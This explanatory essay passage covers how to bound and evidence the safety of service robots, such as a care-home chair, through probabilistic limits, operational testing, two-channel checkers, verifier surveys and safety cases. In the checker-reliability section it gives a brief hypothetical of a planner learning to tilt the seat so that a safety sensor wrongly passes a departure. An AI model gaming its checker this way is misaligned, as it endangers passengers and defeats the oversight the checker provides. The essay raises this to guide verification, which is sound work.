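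The drawback is that the robot may do nothing useful. The chair can't rule out a perched passenger, a kitchen robot can't rule out a child behind a cupboard door, and staying still can harm a resident who needs to get to the toilet or out of a burning building. A probabilistic limit makes it possible to weigh these harms against each other. It also fits ISO's definition of risk.

Worst-case limits still depend on judgements about probability. The stopping-distance proof assumes that nobody moves faster than *V*. A designer who sets *V* at 1.5 metres per second has decided that running children are rare enough to leave out, without writing down how rare. With a probabilistic limit, the designer at least has to state that probability, so others can dispute it. But a probability based on little evidence can look more reliable than an openly stated assumption.

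The choice should depend on how inconvenient caution is and how bad the harm could be. Limiting the chair's speed for the worst-case passenger adds only a few seconds per trip, so there is little reason to calculate probabilities. At the top of a staircase, where a wrong decision could kill, a gate is better than any probability threshold. A probabilistic limit makes sense for ordinary departures, because the worst case can't be excluded and a gentle start keeps most mistakes from causing injury. Even then, the designers should use the unfavourable end of each error rate and assume that the sensors fail together unless they have evidence otherwise. Under those assumptions, the chair with only a cushion and a camera fails the 0.1 per cent limit, so it should ask the passenger to sit back and wait for the backrest sensor to respond.

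## Evidence that a checker can be relied on

Suppose the chair's manufacturer adds the backrest sensor, and the chair waits for its response before setting off. The calculation that favoured this check assumed the sensor responds to only 10 per cent of badly seated passengers. An inspector will want to know where that figure came from and whether it will still hold after the next software update.

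### ISO's test of autonomous decisions

In 2020, ISO published a collection of test methods for personal care robots, ISO/TR 23482-1. Clause 17 describes a test of the "reliability of autonomous decisions and actions". ISO labels it "universal", meaning it applies to every type of personal care robot, including the chair. The manufacturer still chooses which tests to run, based on its own risk assessment, and may use others instead.

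The clause takes up about one page, compared with more than ten for the tests of a robot's stability while travelling. Its only test, object identification, has headings for the principle, apparatus and procedure. Unlike the noise and stability tests, it has no heading for pass/fail criteria, so the manufacturer probably has to decide how many mistakes are too many. Identifying objects is also only part of making a decision. The handbag accident happened even though the camera had correctly identified a person on the seat.

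ISO warned that these methods had not yet been widely used or evaluated. Too few laboratories could run them to hold a round-robin trial, in which several laboratories test the same product to see whether their results agree.

A public procedure for farm robots shows what such a test might involve. In the *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure* (2025) from ARRNet, a British network on the regulation of agricultural robots, the robot stands still with its sensors running. Testers place a person or object at a measured distance, or move it across the robot's view. They record whether, when and at what distance the robot detects it, then repeat the trial with other distances, angles, lighting, objects and degrees of concealment. ARRNet's test subjects are dummies 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall and adults in light, dark and high-visibility clothing, some carrying a tray or a box. They include no children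 and nobody lying on the ground, like the toddler the security robot failed to detect.

Many standards use even simpler stand-ins. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes cylinders and cones that represent bodies and limbs. The standard for driverless industrial trucks uses one dark cylinder for a standing person and another for a person lying down. Simple shapes make tests repeatable, but the tests cover only detection. The paper also gives the example of a litter-collecting robot that picks up somebody's medical supplies. Its sensors may detect the supplies, but the robot wrongly treats them as rubbish.

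### What a set of test scenes can show

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) explain that testers of self-driving cars often use coverage, the share of listed conditions they have tried, to decide when to stop. Even full coverage doesn't show how likely an accident is. For example, five distances, five angles, four light levels, three degrees of concealment and six objects make 1,800 scenes, and a robot that passes them all has handled each scene once. The list of conditions also depends on arbitrary choices, such as dividing distance into five steps instead of fifty.

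The measure testers use also matters. Zheng and colleagues point out that a traditional measure, the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate, correlates only weakly with the number of defects found. They prefer to count combinations of objects, positions and interactions.

To estimate risk, testers need to know how often each kind of scene occurs in real use. Zhao and colleagues define this risk as the probability that the robot fails in a scene drawn at random from real use. If *w* is the share of real trips that involve one kind of scene, and *f* is the robot's failure rate in such scenes, that probability is the sum of *wf* over all kinds.

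| Passenger | Share of real trips | Wrong decisions in tests | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting upright | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Leaning forward | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Child on lap | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.3% |

With these made-up numbers, a laboratory that ran the same number of trials of each kind would record about 7 per cent wrong decisions, although the rate in use would be 0.3 per cent. If children rode on laps in 2 per cent of trips, the rate in use would rise to about 0.5 per cent, even though the chair had not changed. The manufacturer therefore has to find out how people in care homes sit, as well as how the chair responds to them.

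Deliberately difficult scenes are still useful for finding faults, but some faults are more worth fixing than others. Zhao and colleagues cite research on large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing ten of these prevents one failure every 500 years, and fixing a single bug that causes a failure every five years prevents 100 times as many.

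### How many hours without a failure?

Testers can get the right mix of scenes by running the robot in normal use and waiting. The difficulty is how long they have to wait. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of *p* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 per cent when

*n* = ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

Doctors know this as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. If 30 operations in a row have no complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as 10 per cent.

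A robot function at performance level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer needs 3 million hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340 years for one robot running day and night. With a hundred robots, this would take almost three and a half years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

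Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a robot with a failure rate of *p* or worse would complete the trial without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. Even a robot ten times more reliable than required has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3 million hours, and so failing the trial.

The same arithmetic applies to decisions. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent per departure, the chair must make 3,000 departures without a wrong one, which takes 300 days at ten trips a day. The limit that would match performance level d is about one wrong departure in 400,000, and supporting it takes 1.2 million such departures, or nearly 330 years. Somebody also has to notice any wrong departures, including those in which nobody falls.

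*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) recommends combining operating experience with evidence from design and verification, because failure-free operation alone could never show that some systems are as reliable as they need to be. The paper uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which assessors state only what the earlier evidence justifies and make the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

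A simplified example shows how much this can reduce testing. Suppose proofs and design reviews make assessors 90 per cent sure that a robot fails dangerously no more than once in 10 million hours. For the remaining 10 per cent, they assume it fails just over once in a million hours, the unacceptable rate hardest to detect. They then need about 830,000 failure-free hours to be 95 per cent sure that the robot meets level d. If they are only 50 per cent sure at the start, they need 3.3 million hours, slightly more than under the rule of three. The shorter test is therefore justified only if the assessors had good reason to be 90 per cent sure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make testing feasible for self-driving cars if confidence in them is already fairly high.

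### What a checker's records leave out

Records from use can also mislead if they lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a checker that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, it makes two false stops and misses two hazards, so it is 99.992 per cent accurate. But if only 50 of those situations are hazardous, it misses 4 per cent of the hazards.

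Assessors could not learn this from a log that recorded only "four errors". Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to be cautious about the missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

It can be hard to tell whether an error occurred, and what kind. Analysts can observe what happens after the checker allows a movement, but not what would have happened if it hadn't stopped the car. A safe outcome after a stop doesn't show that the stop was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct the alternative in a simulation, using data from before the stop, so a useful log contains the checker's inputs, its software version and the conditions at the time. The simulation may still be wrong about how a person would have moved, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't account for that uncertainty.

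### After a software update

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues list software updates among the reasons the rate may change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore requires that tests behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software. An update that corrects one fault may introduce another that could not have shown up in earlier tests.

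A manufacturer that updates its robots every month would need to run about 4,100 of them around the clock to collect 3 million hours on each version, and it would have the result only when that version was due to be replaced.

The old hours still have some value if there is good reason to believe the new version is no worse. Salako and Muhammad mention statistical methods for carrying evidence over in such cases. It is easy to argue that a version is no worse when the change is a new language on the chair's display, but hard when the change is a retrained neural network, because retraining can change the network's response to any image.

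Keeping the checker separate from the planner helps because a proof about the checker's code remains valid when only the planner changes. The checker's measured error rate may still change, because a new planner makes different proposals. For example, a checker that missed 1 per cent of the old planner's dangerous proposals could miss half of the new planner's.

Evidence can also go out of date when a robot's surroundings change. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's draft proposal, would require a new certification or a revised operating domain if a robot's environment drifts too far from the one it was certified in, even if the robot hasn't changed. It would also add any confirmed failure that prompts a new certification to the tests for that certification. For the chair, that would mean testing every later version with a passenger reaching for a handbag.

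### A complex part and a simple one

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. Nobody could plausibly claim that the main system had no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The difficulty of assessing this pair led to *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012), which presents a new way to combine evidence about two such systems, or channels.

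Two complex channels rarely fail independently, because situations that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple channel is *perfect*, meaning it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand (a situation in which the system has to act), and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

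1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does.
3. So the system can fail only if the simple channel is imperfect and the complex channel fails on this demand.
4. Perfection is a fixed property of the design. Knowing that the simple channel is imperfect reveals nothing about whether the complex one will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

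The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

If *p*A is 1 in 1,000 and *p*B is 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. Engineers would need about 300,000 demands without a failure to show this by testing the whole system, but only about 3,000 to support the figure for the complex channel.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the simple channel is perfect and the system never fails in this way, and a 1 per cent chance that the channel has a flaw and the system may fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands. A company with a thousand robots can't spread this risk across them, because either all of them have the flaw or none do.

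Assessors must also allow for causes that defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding of what the system must do. If *C* is the probability of such a cause, the bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, which makes the bound about 2 in 100,000. Improving the simple channel cannot bring the bound below *C*. For service robots, *C* is probably larger. If dirt on a shared camera makes both the planner and the checker fail on 1 in 10,000 demands, the bound rises to 11 in 100,000.

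### Which checkers qualify

The same reasoning applies to a planner and its checker. If the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the checker has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, dangerous mistakes get through at most once in 100,000 hours, apart from those with shared causes. A better planner doesn't reduce false stops in this way, because the checker alone causes them.

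A claim that the checker is perfect needs strong evidence. The checker must be very simple, or engineers must prove its code correct with a computer, preferably both. If testing then reveals even one failure, the claim is false, and Littlewood and Rushby require the channel to be replaced completely. They consider values of *p*B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

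The checker's rule must also be right. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because the data showed the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate its designers considered implausible. The monitor worked as specified, but Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there, because implausible data was a poor sign of the fault it was supposed to detect.

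For the chair, a circuit that cuts the drive while the belt switch is open might qualify as possibly perfect, but a neural network that judges whether the passenger is seated does not, because engineers already know that it makes mistakes. Its *p*B is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than the planner's own failure rate. Proving the network's code correct wouldn't change that, because camera images indicate posture more reliably in some cases than in others, and engineers have to measure that reliability as an error rate.

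A learned checker may still catch most of the planner's mistakes, but engineers need to know how often both fail. Suppose 1 per cent of scenes are difficult. In those, the planner makes a dangerous proposal 9 per cent of the time and the checker misses half of the dangerous proposals. In easy scenes, the rates are 0.01 and 0.5 per cent. Overall, the planner fails in about 1 in 1,000 scenes and the checker has a miss rate of about 1 in 100, as in the example above. Both fail in about 1 in 2,200 scenes, even if their errors are independent within each kind of scene. Multiplying the two overall rates would give only 1 in 100,000.

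### "No Free Checker"

The evidence for most checks of this kind is weaker than their accuracy figures suggest. *No Free Checker*, the September 2026 survey by Wan and colleagues, covers about 150 "verifiers", its term for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, including tools for training planners. The survey compares verifiers by *availability* (how few resources a verdict takes, and how early and often verdicts come) and *credibility* (how much one can infer about the task from a good score).

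| Family | Source of the verdict | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A person who watches the robot or takes over | Expensive and infrequent | Closest to what people want, but people can be inconsistent |
| Rule-based and formal | A criterion fixed in advance | Cheap once the necessary information is available | Sometimes a proof, if the rule, measurements and physical model are right |
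| Learned and pretrained | A neural network that judges the behaviour | Cheap and frequent | Depends on the data used to train and test it |
| Model-intrinsic | Signals that the robot's own model already computes | Almost free | Indirect, because the signals describe the model and not the task |

Wan and colleagues find that a checker's verdicts are less credible the earlier they come and the less work they take to produce. A network's uncertainty about its own movements takes almost no work to read, but a network that doesn't recognise a danger may be quite certain. Rule-based checks fit this pattern less well, since they take little computation and offer the strongest guarantees in the survey. The difficulty is getting the information they need, such as the exact position of every object, which a real robot can only estimate. The trade-off is a judgement based on published work, as no experiment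 compared all four families of checker on one robot.

How reliable a checker must be depends on its use. When engineers use one to select training data, occasional errors average out. A checker that decides whether a robot may move must be more reliable, especially if the planner learns from its decisions, because training then teaches the planner to do things the checker wrongly accepts. For example, if the chair's planner was penalized for each blocked departure, it might learn to tilt the seat until the passenger's back touched the sensor. All the accuracy figures in the survey come from tests in which no system searched for the checker's weaknesses in this way.

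Wan and colleagues ask researchers to report nine measures:

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | How many independent runs lie behind each success rate |
| Errors by type | Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately |
| Source of the runs | Whether they come from a human operator, a script or the planner under test |
| Agreement with people | How often the verifier agrees with human judges, and how often the judges agree with each other |
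| Calibration | Whether behaviour scored at 80 per cent succeeds 80 per cent of the time |
| Transfer to other robots | How much the error grows on an unfamiliar type of robot |
| Genuine improvement | How much of a planner's improvement other verifiers confirm |
| Error over training | Whether the verifier gets worse as the planner learns from it |
| Errors under search | Bad behaviour that the verifier accepts when somebody looks for it |

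If a planner's score rises by 40 points on the verifier used to train it but by 10 on verifiers it never trained with, only a quarter of the improvement is confirmed. The source of the runs also matters, because the accuracy of one verifier in the survey differed by eight points between real and AI-generated video.

These measures would make many published claims easier to judge, but a safety engineer also needs to know at least two other things: how long a verdict takes and how serious the harm from a wrong acceptance could be. None of the nine records the time, although Wan and colleagues list speed as a requirement for checks during operation. The count of wrong acceptances doesn't reflect severity, because it counts a dropped spoon the same as a broken hip.

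### The safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough for the chair, so the manufacturer can combine proofs, trials and experience from care homes in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that York's guidance covers. Part of the chair's might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The drive stays off until both seat sensors respond | Proof of the checker's code | The chair runs a different version of the code |
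| The sensors rarely respond to a badly seated passenger | Trials with people in many postures | Residents sit in ways the trials left out |
| A wrong departure rarely injures anyone | Tests of the gentle start with dummies | Frail passengers slide more easily than dummies |
| These claims remain true in use | Records from care homes | Staff don't report near misses |

This layout exposes gaps between the pieces of evidence. The proof in the first row relies on a sensor's response being meaningful, and only the trials in the second row support that assumption. The layout also shows which claims an update affects. For example, a new cushion would require new trials but might leave the proof intact.

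The main objection to a safety case is that it can rationalise a decision already made. Its author usually works for the manufacturer and often starts writing when the design is finished and the launch date is set. An author in that position looks for evidence that the chair is safe and will probably find some. A reviewer who receives 300 pages of this evidence may not notice that nobody tested a passenger with a child on their lap. A fixed test with a pass mark gives the author less freedom to select favourable evidence.

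One reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the document. Salako and Muhammad describe Assurance 2.0, which includes "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and keeps the case up to date as evidence arrives. The last column of the table is a simple version of this. The column works better if somebody outside the design team fills it in, and if the manufacturer decides before launch which results would make it withdraw a claim. Fixed tests are also imperfect, because manufacturers can design a robot to pass them. The objection therefore seems strongest against cases that a manufacturer writes late and reviews itself.

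A robot can also test its safety case while it operates. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the case. Such monitors are needed only to protect people if the case is wrong. For example, the chair could record how often the weight on the cushion shifts sharply just after departure, which suggests that the passenger was not sitting back. If the manufacturer expected this once in 1,000 trips, based on the trials, and it happens once in 100, the claim about the sensors is probably false, and the manufacturer should act even if nobody has fallen.

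The manufacturer can gather some of this evidence before the chair is in wide use. Salako and Muhammad cite a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for releasing self-driving cars in stages, where each period of safe operation justifies a slightly larger next stage. The manufacturer might begin with ten chairs and a carer walking beside each one. At ten trips a day each, the chairs would make 3,000 departures in a month, enough to support the 0.1 per cent limit if the carers saw no wrong departure. The carers would have to avoid correcting anyone's posture before the chair decided whether to depart. Otherwise, the results would cover only passengers whom a carer had already seated properly.
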